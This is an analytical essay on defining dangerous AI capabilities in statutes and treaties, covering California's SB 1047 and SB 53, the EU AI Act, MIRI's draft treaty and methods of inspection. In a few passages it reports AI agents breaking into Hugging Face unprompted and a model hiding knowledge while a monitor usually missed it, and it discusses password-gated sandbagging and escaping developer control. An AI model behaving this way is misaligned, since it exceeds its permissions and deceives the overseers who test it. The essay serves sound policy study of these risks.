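A statute can define a dangerous capability precisely by naming a test, a score and the conditions of testing. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and the EU AI Act instead describe harms or compare models with one another, leaving developers, regulators and courts to work out which models fit the description.

The definition has to be precise enough for a developer to tell whether the law applies before training or releasing a model. A court must also be able to decide afterwards, from evidence, whether the developer broke the law. In the United States, courts can strike down a penal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

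*California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that developers can apply before they begin training, and that outsiders can verify. All three aims favor counting training operations over measuring capabilities.

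### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not drive faster than 65 miles an hour" is a rule, because a radar gun can measure whether someone broke it. "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard, because a judge has to consider the weather, the traffic and the road. A training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a rule, while "could enable mass casualties" is a standard, because someone has to judge whom the model would help, how much, and how likely they would be to succeed.

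A rule is easy to apply but serves its purpose poorly in borderline cases. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP stays below a threshold of 10^26, even though its model is practically as capable as one that meets the threshold. A standard can cover that model, but the developer may not find out until it is in court. Until then, a cautious company may hold back a harmless model while a less cautious company releases a dangerous one.

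A capability limit can be written as a rule or as a standard. "Takes over this simulated network in more than one run in ten" is a rule that anyone with the network and the model can check. But the more exactly legislators specify the test, the less its result reveals about how the model would perform on other networks.

### How SB 1047 changed

California's SB 1047 began in February 2024 with a definition based on capability and ended in August with one based on compute, cost and reasonable care. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. Another clause added models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

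The similarity clause would have accounted for gains in algorithmic efficiency by covering equally capable models trained with less compute. But it had no firm reference point in 2024, because a developer would have had to compare its model's scores with those of a model nobody had yet released.

On 5 June, legislators deleted the similarity clause, which they had already narrowed once, from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). They also added a second condition, that the training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Developers could now tell whether they were covered, but a model whose training compute cost $90 million was exempt even if it was as capable as a covered one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls such clauses "a bit of a fudge" but defends them on the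 grounds that AI changes too fast for a perfect definition.

The February text also defined a "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to enable any of several harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
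- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

The burden of proof was on the developer. To escape most of the duties, it had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had such a capability or came close to one. It had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. Since a model's failure on a test rarely proves that it lacks the ability, few developers of leading models could have honestly certified this. The June amendments changed the standard to "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Later committee amendments removed the exemption, according to the California Assembly's official analysis, *SB 1047*.

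Over seven months, the bill's focus shifted from a model's capabilities to its developer's conduct. The version that the California Legislature passed in August no longer used the term "hazardous capability". It would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", take reasonable care to prevent it, and not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The state's Attorney General would have had to bring the case. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

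Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In a passage Transformer quotes, he questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computations or on a system's actual risks. The February version had come closer to regulating by actual risks than the version he vetoed.

### The EU's "most advanced models"

The EU AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This definition compares models with each other and doesn't mention harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model can qualify if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by appropriate technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria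 for designation, in Annex XIII, include training compute, benchmark results and the number of users, so a model can qualify partly because many people use it.

The compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP decides who has to prove what. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities:

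1. The developer notifies the Commission and submits its arguments, including benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, forecasts of them.
2. The Commission considers whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. It also takes into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.
3. Before rejecting the arguments, it must let the developer see a draft decision and respond.
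4. If it accepts them, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The duties apply while the Commission decides, so a developer can't delay them by filing a weak case. In its rebuttal, a developer can't argue that safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, put its model outside the definition, although it can use those refusals to meet its duty to reduce risk.

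This combination gives developers a number to plan around and a way to avoid coverage if the number is misleading. It works less well for efficient models. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is legally covered as soon as it matches the most advanced models. But developers have to notify the Commission only when a model reaches the compute threshold or when they make a large modification to a model that is already covered. Otherwise, the Commission has to discover the model itself unless the developer volunteers the information.

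The Commission also had to decide which models are "general-purpose". The Act defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission concluded that it was not feasible to list those tasks precisely, and chose to apply the definition mainly by counting the operations used in training. It set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text, and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is exempt.

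### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 defines a risk, not a capability. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
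- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

SB 53's clause on cyberattacks is narrower than the one in its predecessor, SB 1047, which covered a model that gave someone precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that lets a skilled criminal attack ten times as many hospitals may not meet the definition if the criminal directs each step.

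The definition also depends on how likely the harm must be. As originally proposed, New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a model had a 2% chance of contributing to a thousand deaths, a court could easily call that risk foreseeable and material, but hardly probable.

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" to specify what large developers must assess, report and plan for, but it doesn't ban models that pose such a risk. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its published framework. The American Enterprise Institute favors starting with this kind of transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But developers can set very different thresholds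 for the same danger, and a developer with a vaguer threshold is harder to sue.

| Text | What it measures | Baseline | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Whether people could use the model to cause listed harms | What people could do without a covered model | Developer must exclude the capability to escape most duties |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent listed harms | Information an ordinary person could find without a covered model | Attorney General must show a lack of care |
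| EU AI Act | Whether the model matches the most advanced ones | The most advanced models at the time | Above 10^25 FLOP, developer must rebut the presumption |
| SB 53 | Risk of mass injury or $1 billion in damage | Public information from sources other than foundation models | Attorney General must show a breach of the developer's duties |

### Uplift over what, and for whom

The two California texts exclude harm from information that is already public, but they treat information from other AI models differently. Under the August version of SB 1047, harm from information didn't count if an ordinary person could get the information from any source other than a covered model. Those sources included small open-weight models trained with too little compute to be covered, so the exclusion would have grown as small models improved.

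SB 53 avoids this by excluding only information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This baseline is close to an internet search without AI, but it can still shift. If someone posts a model's answer on a website, a developer could argue that the information is now public. A fixed date, like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High level for biology, would keep the baseline from shifting.

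Much of the uplift may also come from help with troubleshooting rather than from information. A novice with a published laboratory protocol may still fail without someone to explain what went wrong. SB 53's phrase "substantially similar form" leaves room to argue that personal troubleshooting is different from a protocol in a journal. A clearer law would exclude only facts and always count tailored help.

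A drafter also has to choose whose success to measure, and how. Suppose a model raises novices' chance of making a weapon from 1% to 5%, and experts' chance from 60% to 65%. Novices gain more in relative terms, because their chance is now five times as high, but experts gain five percentage points to the novices' four. A phrase such as "significantly more difficult" doesn't specify which comparison a court should make. The number of people in each group matters too. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts tried, the model would add an average of 40 successes among the novices and 0.5 among the experts.

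### Safeguards and elicitation

The February version of SB 1047 counted a capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The August version let developers take safeguards into account "as appropriate" when they tested. The February approach suits rules about which models to supervise, which should ignore safeguards because someone could steal the model or bypass them. If the rule is about whether a company may sell access, the August approach fits better, because how well the safeguards work can then be considered. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so either both or neither should be supervised, but a company might be allowed to sell access to only one of them.

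A definition that ignores safeguards and allows fine-tuning needs to limit the testers' effort. With enough additional training, experts could give almost any model a dangerous ability, and the test would then measure their work more than the developer's. The February text set no such limit. A statute could limit testers to 1% of the model's original training compute, which is more than most fine-tuning takes, and to a stated budget for each attempt.

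### When a modified model becomes a new one

Legislators have mostly used compute to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The table compares three approaches for original models trained with 1.2 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

| Text | Compute at which a modification makes a new model | Original used 1.2 × 10^26 | Original used 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | More than 25% of the original | 3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
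| SB 1047, August 2024 | 3 × 10^25, if it also costs over $10 million | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, 2025 | More than a third of the original | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

The EU figure applies when another company modifies the model. If the original developer modifies it, the Commission treats the result as the same model and expects the developer to keep assessing it. In principle, the Commission holds that a second company should take on duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it uses the one-third criterion as a proxy for such a change. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

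All of these amounts are at least 25 times what fine-tuning typically takes for the smaller model in the table. Thresholds this high can identify a company that has practically built a new model, but not someone who removes a model's safeguards or trains it to attack networks with far less compute.

SB 1047 was meant to cover smaller changes by holding the original developer responsible for "derivatives" of its model, but the August definition has a gap. It lists unmodified copies, copies changed in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. It includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition omits cheaply fine-tuned copies, which are probably the most common kind. A court might have treated such a copy as the covered model itself, but the developer could not have been sure of that.

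A capability-based law could instead require anyone who offers a modified version of a dangerous or nearly dangerous model to run a short screening test. The full test would follow only if the score had risen.

### A sample definition for cyberattack

The following invented definition makes these choices for the earlier example of an attack on a simulated company network:

1. A model has a dangerous cyberattack capability if, without human help, it takes full control of a reference network in more than 10% of runs.
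2. A reference network is a simulated company network with current software and automated monitoring, which a professional would need 20 to 40 hours to take over. The testing body certifies each network.
3. Testers remove the model's safeguards. They may fine-tune it with up to 1% of its training compute and spend up to $200 on each run.
4. Testers make 100 runs on one reference network. The model counts as having the capability unless the results rule out a success rate above 10% with 95% confidence.
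5. A modified model needs a new test if it does better than the original on a published screening test.

Clause 4 puts the burden of proof on the developer. A model with a true success rate of 10% would have only about a 2% chance of four or fewer successes in 100 runs, but a 6% chance of five or fewer. The developer can therefore show that a model falls outside the definition only if it succeeds four times or fewer. If the regulator had to prove that the rate was above 10%, it would need at least 16 successes. For any result from 5 to 15, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

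Suppose a model takes over the network in 9 runs. The table shows how the outcome would change if legislators or testers made one choice differently.

| Test | Successes in 100 runs | If the developer must rule it out | If the regulator must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | 9 | Covered | Not covered |
| Safeguards left on | 0 | Not covered | Not covered |
| No fine-tuning | 3 | Not covered | Not covered |
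| A skilled person corrects its mistakes | 35 | Covered | Covered |
| Another certified network | 17 | Covered | Covered |

The last row shows a flaw in the definition. Both networks meet clause 2, but a network that takes a professional 20 hours can be much easier for a model than one that takes 40. Spreading the runs over several networks would make the result depend less on which one the testers picked. Clause 2 also requires some of the judgment that the rest of the definition removes. A developer could dispute whether a professional needs 20 hours, and even AISI has few human timings for long tasks.

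A court can apply this definition more easily than a developer can, because the court only has to check the records of 100 runs and count the successes. The developer can't know the result before training, but it can test checkpoints on a practice network built to the same specification. If it got 9 successes there, it would know it was close to the limit and should prepare for the statute to apply.

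The existing texts would treat this model differently. If its developer had trained it with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, SB 53 would not cover it. The EU would presume that it had high-impact capabilities, but the developer might rebut this if the model was good at hacking and otherwise mediocre. The February version of SB 1047 would have covered it only if it performed like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Someone would then have had to judge whether an ability to take over a company network could lead to $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

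### Delegation to a technical body

A definition this detailed would go out of date quickly, as models reach top scores on the tests and defenders improve. Legislatures can avoid rewriting the law each time by stating the harm in the statute and letting a technical body choose the tests. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to develop a "dynamic definition" of frontier models. CAISI would base it on capabilities relevant to the risks, consult the private sector and update it regularly.

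The Center for Data Innovation wants its proposed definition to follow dangerous capabilities and also to cover a relatively small number of models. CAISI could not do both once many models had a dangerous capability, so Congress would need to say which aim comes first.

Delegating the power to update a definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks when necessary. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, both should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that an internal note prioritized reviewing the compute threshold but not the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold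 a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in late July.

If the body that defines a dangerous capability updates its definition often, a developer could begin a training run under one version and finish under another, because a run can last more than four months. For duties such as reporting, the law could apply the version in force when training began. A ban on releasing dangerous models should use the newest version, even if the developer gets little notice, because using the older one would put the public at risk to protect the developer's plans.

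Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a serious risk because the developers have most of the expertise and control access to the models. The government has also accepted Anthropic's promise of computing power for joint research. Developers could press for a lenient test, and large ones might accept an expensive test that their smaller competitors couldn't afford. Transformer similarly warns that requiring dangerous-capability tests for every new model would ruin many startups.

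The August version of SB 1047 had some protection against capture. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve any new compute thresholds. Its members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated or take instructions from anyone, although one seat was for someone from the AI industry. But whoever appointed a member could dismiss them at will, which left the board open to political pressure. Fixed terms and published reasons for each change would protect a technical body better. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal has no comparable rules on independence.

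The legislature should decide matters of value, which are the harm, the baseline, the burden of proof and the acceptable success rate. The technical body should handle measurement by building the networks, certifying their difficulty and replacing them as they go out of date. It could then keep the test current, but could not raise the acceptable level of danger under pressure from a company or a president.

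### Tests that have to stay secret

Some test content has to be secret, to stop developers from training for the test and to keep dangerous information from spreading. But developers that can't see the test can't be sure in advance whether the statute covers them, and will find it hard to challenge the result.

The California bills addressed this problem for companies' own documents. SB 1047 allowed developers to redact their published protocols to protect public safety or trade secrets, but the Attorney General and outside auditors could see the full versions. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. SB 53 lets companies redact documents for similar reasons. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as secrecy permits, describe what they removed and why.

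A government test would need to reverse this arrangement, with the regulator keeping the secrets and the developer getting limited access. The regulator could publish the type of task, the scoring method, the budget and the passing score, along with retired tests for developers to practice on. If a developer disputed a result, its security-cleared experts could inspect the test and the records under a court order, and an independent tester could repeat the test on a new network of the same difficulty. A judge could then decide the case without making the test public.

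This would still give developers less certainty than a compute threshold, but far more than Anthropic had when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026.

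## How can a capability limit be written into a treaty?

A treaty can ban a dangerous capability in one sentence, but each government then has to check whether the others comply. Within a country, a regulator can demand a developer's records and a court can settle what an unclear definition means, but rival governments have no common court unless they agree to create one. They may also keep their most capable models secret, and a good test for a dangerous capability can contain knowledge they don't want to share.

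If the United States and China adopted the earlier sample definition of a dangerous cyberattack capability, under which testers run a model 100 times against a certified network, they would need a network that both governments trusted. Each would also have to let foreign inspectors remove the safeguards from its models. Mistakes would have worse consequences than under national regulation. A company loses money if a national regulator wrongly classifies its model as dangerous, but if a treaty body makes the same mistake, other countries might impose sanctions or, under MIRI's draft treaty, even use force.

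### MIRI's definition of superintelligence

MIRI's draft prohibits artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition describes exactly what MIRI fears, but no inspector could apply it, because a model could pass a real test only by destroying humanity, and a model that failed a simulated test might still succeed in the real world.

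The draft therefore surrounds the ban with rules that inspectors can check. Besides the cap of 10^24 FLOP on training, they include the following:

- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which limits improvements to models that already exist.
- Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must let officials examine all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing.
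- These runs may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility.

If a developer breaks the training limits without authorization, the parties must presume that it was trying to create superintelligence, which the treaty bans. An accuser would only have to show that someone had carried out an unauthorized run of, say, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and would not have to prove what the model could do or what its developer wanted. Unlike the EU AI Act's presumption, this one has no procedure for rebutting it. However, a technical body can authorize exceptions in advance for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

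The technical body can still test the capabilities of models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits should change. These tests need not be nearly as accurate as those used to enforce a direct ban, because an inaccurate result might lead the parties to set the compute cap too high or too low but would not by itself put a country in breach.

### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

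*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier, shorter draft treaty that sets the same main compute limit. It explicitly describes compute as a proxy for capability and separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

| | Miotti, 2023 | MIRI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Lower threshold | 10^21 FLOP: developers must show safeguards | 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring |
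| Existing models above the cap | Banned | Still allowed, with limits on post-training |
| Capability ban | Human-level AI, superintelligence and other highly dangerous systems | Superintelligence |
| Verification | Mostly left to a future agency | Set out in the draft |
| Disputes | Negotiation or other peaceful means | A council of the United States and China |

The two caps count operations differently. Chips can calculate with 32-bit numbers or with less precise 16-bit and 8-bit ones, which are faster. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition could leave out most of the work in a modern training run. MIRI's draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

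Miotti's treaty would ban AI with human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", but it includes no test for this. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether the leading models of 2026 already qualify, and the treaty gives nobody the power to decide. Its ban on possessing models above the compute cap would also cause problems immediately, because Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, and no government could recall the ones whose weights anyone can download.

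Miotti still allows countries to adopt stricter national rules based on benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities. Governments could learn from these rules which definitions work before they try to enforce one against each other.

### Red lines that name capabilities

Other proposals start with the capabilities themselves. In March 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists published five red lines that no AI system should cross. The table shows how inspectors might check each one if they had access to the model.

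| Red line | Possible test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself without human approval and help | Can it copy itself to another server in a simulation? | Tests of self-improvement are poorly developed |
| Unduly increasing its own power and influence | Watch its behavior in tests and in use | No agreed meaning of "unduly" |
| Substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction | Trials with volunteers and harmless substitutes | Slow, and the content is sensitive |
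| Carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses | Attacks on simulated networks | Hard to convert a score into losses |
| Consistently misleading developers or regulators about the other red lines | Have it hide an ability and see whether testers notice | A model that crosses this line may pass |

The limit on cyberattacks is the easiest to verify, because testers can repeat an attack many times and count the successes. But existing models may already exceed it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and the company's newer models have taken over AISI's hardest simulated network. A treaty that adopted this limit now might put the United States in breach on the day it took effect, so the drafters would have to exempt existing models, require their removal or raise the limit.

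The limit on deception affects all the others, because a model that hides its abilities could pass the tests for them. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to hide dangerous knowledge, the company's own monitor usually missed the deception. Foreign inspectors with less access would probably do worse, and they would also have to consider that the host government might have trained the model to hide its abilities.

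The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It left the choice of lines to governments but suggested examples. Some are capabilities, such as self-replication, while others are uses, such as mass surveillance or giving AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons. Testing a model can't verify a limit on use, because the same model could advise a general or make the general's decisions. Inspectors would have to examine the whole command system, which a government would be very reluctant to show a rival.

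### A measured limit, as in the 1974 test ban

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for compute caps and argue that numbers prevent disputes over vague wording. The two governments did agree on what the limit meant, but they argued for years about how to measure yields.

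Each side estimated the other's yields from earthquake waves, using a formula of the form

m = a + b · log₁₀(Y)

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend partly on the local rock. American scientists knew the rock at their own test site in Nevada, but the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the waves more efficiently. Suppose b was 0.75 and the Soviet rock added 0.35 to the magnitude. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then look, by the Nevada formula, like one of about 440 kilotons. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and many seismologists disagreed. The two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the treaty took effect in 1990, 16 years after they had signed it.

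An AI version would set a maximum score on an agreed test, such as taking over a reference network in no more than 10% of runs. Elicitation would cause the same kind of dispute as the rock did, because a tester with better tools gets a higher score from the same model. The two governments could prepare by each testing the same open-weight model with its own methods. If one got 12% and the other 30%, they would know their methods differed before either accused the other of cheating.

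A limit on a model's capability is harder to verify than a limit on underground nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground, so other countries can measure it from thousands of kilometres away even if the government testing it wants to keep it secret, but nobody can measure a model's score without running the model. A test explosion is also over in an instant, whereas a model that passes an inspection can become more capable when someone fine-tunes it or gives it better tools.

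### Two numbers, as for missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement between exporting countries that began in 1987, defines a capability with two numbers. Its members normally refuse to export complete rockets that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The rule applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the rocket, so it covers space rockets too. It also takes into account that a rocket can fly less far with a heavier load. A rocket built to carry 400 kilograms for 400 kilometres may be covered if it could carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

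For AI, the two numbers might be the difficulty of an attack and its cost. A rule could cover any model able to complete an attack that would take a professional 20 hours, at an average cost of $200 or less per success. Testers would calculate the average cost by dividing the cost of a run by the success rate. A model that succeeds once in ten runs at $20 a run would count the same as one that succeeds every time at $200 a run. The rule would therefore account for attackers who make up for a weaker model by running it more times, which a limit on the success rate alone would not.

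But engineers can estimate a rocket's range from its weight, fuel and engines, whereas nobody can work out a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. A country that buys a rocket has to receive it, but a foreign customer can use a model over the internet without getting a copy, so a similar AI agreement would have to cover access as well as transfers of weights. And because the regime controls exports rather than possession, an agreement like it wouldn't stop any member from building the model for itself.

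### A purpose and a list, as for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines a broad ban with detailed lists. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and amount fit that purpose. Separate lists name the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must monitor. A poison that isn't on the lists is still illegal as a weapon, as the Novichok nerve agents were before the convention's members added them in 2019.

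An AI treaty could similarly ban the development of models for mass-casualty attacks, and list the tests, training data or techniques that would require inspection. The broad ban would cover methods nobody had foreseen, and technical experts could update the list. MIRI's list instead limits developers to approved techniques in monitored training runs. This is safer if new methods are the main danger, but it blocks harmless ones until officials approve them.

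Purpose is a poor guide for AI, however. A company has no peaceful use for tonnes of a nerve agent, but it has a good reason to want a model that finds software flaws, so that it can fix them. The same model could be used to attack a hospital's network. Limits on quantity don't help either, because a single model can be copied. A developer can also create a dangerous model by accident, without any forbidden purpose. MIRI's presumption avoids the problem by treating the unauthorized training as proof of a forbidden purpose.

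### Testing a model the other side holds

Even with a good definition, inspectors would have to test a model without stealing it. In MIRI's draft, officials of the technical body test models at the body's facilities or in monitored clusters. Other countries may get a summary of the results but no access to the model. Inspectors can't take data or storage devices away from a training site. The owner keeps control of its model, but a suspicious rival has to trust the officials who ran the test.

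The test needs protection too. If American inspectors brought secret questions about viruses to a Chinese facility, their hosts could learn what American experts considered dangerous and train the next model to fail similar tests. Before seeing the model, each side could write a large set of tests and lock them in by giving the other side a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The two sides could then draw a few tests at random, check them against the hashes, and retire them after use.

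After testing a model, inspectors would have to confirm that it is the one in use. They could take a hash of its weights during the test and compare it with a hash of the weights on the developer's servers. This would detect a substituted file, but every update to the weights would change the hash and require a new declaration. The hash also wouldn't cover the tools used with the model.

A matching file doesn't prove that the servers are actually using it. MIRI's draft would let officials rerun declared work to check that the declarations are accurate. For a language model, they could pick past queries at random, repeat them with the declared weights, and see whether the answers match. If an undeclared model handled a share q of the queries, the chance of finding at least one mismatch in n checks would be

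1 − (1 − q)^n

With 300 checks, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching a substitution that affected 1% of queries, but only a 26% chance if it affected 0.1%. They would need about 3,000 checks to raise that 26% to 95%. The method assumes that the developer recorded every query. To find unrecorded work, inspectors would have to compare the records with the electricity the chips used and the amount of work the chips could have done.

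Even if every check succeeded, a government might have trained its model to fail capability tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. Fine-tuning might reveal the hidden ability, so inspectors would need the right to fine-tune the model and enough computing power and time to do so. A treaty that relied on such tests would give the more deceptive party an advantage.

### Finding an undeclared model

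A government that wanted to cheat would probably not declare its most dangerous model. MIRI's approach is to look for the chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments could also use sales records, satellite images, interviews with researchers and tips from whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

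Searching for large data centers works much better for enforcing a limit on training than a limit on possession. MIRI's draft lets people keep clusters of up to sixteen H100s undeclared. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter uses one byte. A model that took thousands of chips to train could therefore run on an undeclared cluster, though for few users at a time. If a country had trained such a model before the treaty, or stolen it, the search might never find it.

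Short-notice inspections would also give better evidence of illegal hardware than of illegal capabilities. Under MIRI's draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. These searches could stop a truckload of chips, but staff could delete a model in minutes or send a copy over a network.

MIRI says it chose a compute cap partly because outsiders can verify training compute. Verification still depends on finding the chips, and MIRI acknowledges that large secret clusters would remain a problem.

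### Amendment and veto

The United States and China would govern MIRI's proposed treaty through an Executive Council, which could later add members. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto changes that the technical body proposes. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the treaty. But a veto could also stop the parties from tightening the treaty, which they would need to do as algorithms improved.

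If efficiency tripled every year, a two-year deadlock would let developers get nine times as much out of each operation under an unchanged cap. The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow these gains. In an emergency, the technical body's director can also lower the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The parties could instead agree on a cap that falls automatically every year unless both governments vote to stop it. Either government could then keep the cap falling by withholding its vote, so a veto would favor caution. But a government may be less willing to sign a treaty that will become stricter without its consent, especially since research might slow and make the reductions unnecessary.

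The veto also protects the two most important parties from inspection. The council must approve each short-notice inspection by consensus, so either government could block one on its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote against it, and the accused country has no vote. Even with this stronger right to inspect, no country requested a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

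Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely largely on their own intelligence agencies, which would receive all of the technical body's information. A country that distrusted the council could also act alone. The draft permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort to stop the development of superintelligence, and the council reviews these actions for compliance. Because there is no neutral court, a false alarm could start a war. This gives MIRI another reason to prefer violations defined by what inspectors can count over those that depend on a disputed test score.

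### What the United States and China have agreed

Any such treaty would need the United States and China, which have begun to talk but haven't agreed on a capability to limit. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

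Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which is much broader than MIRI's definition. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, he and Xi agreed to use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* A treaty that banned "superintelligence" without defining it could therefore be read as banning anything from a chatbot to a machine able to destroy humanity.

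Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would include sharing good practice for testing advanced models. Sharing this practice could eventually help with the differences in elicitation that would undermine a shared limit. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it. Trump described the plan to reporters the next day but gave no details of what the guardrails would be or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that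 he had opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the same summit.

The most specific commitment is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed on (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Like the Global Call's examples about nuclear weapons, it limits how armies may use a model rather than what the model may be able to do, so testing the model couldn't verify it.

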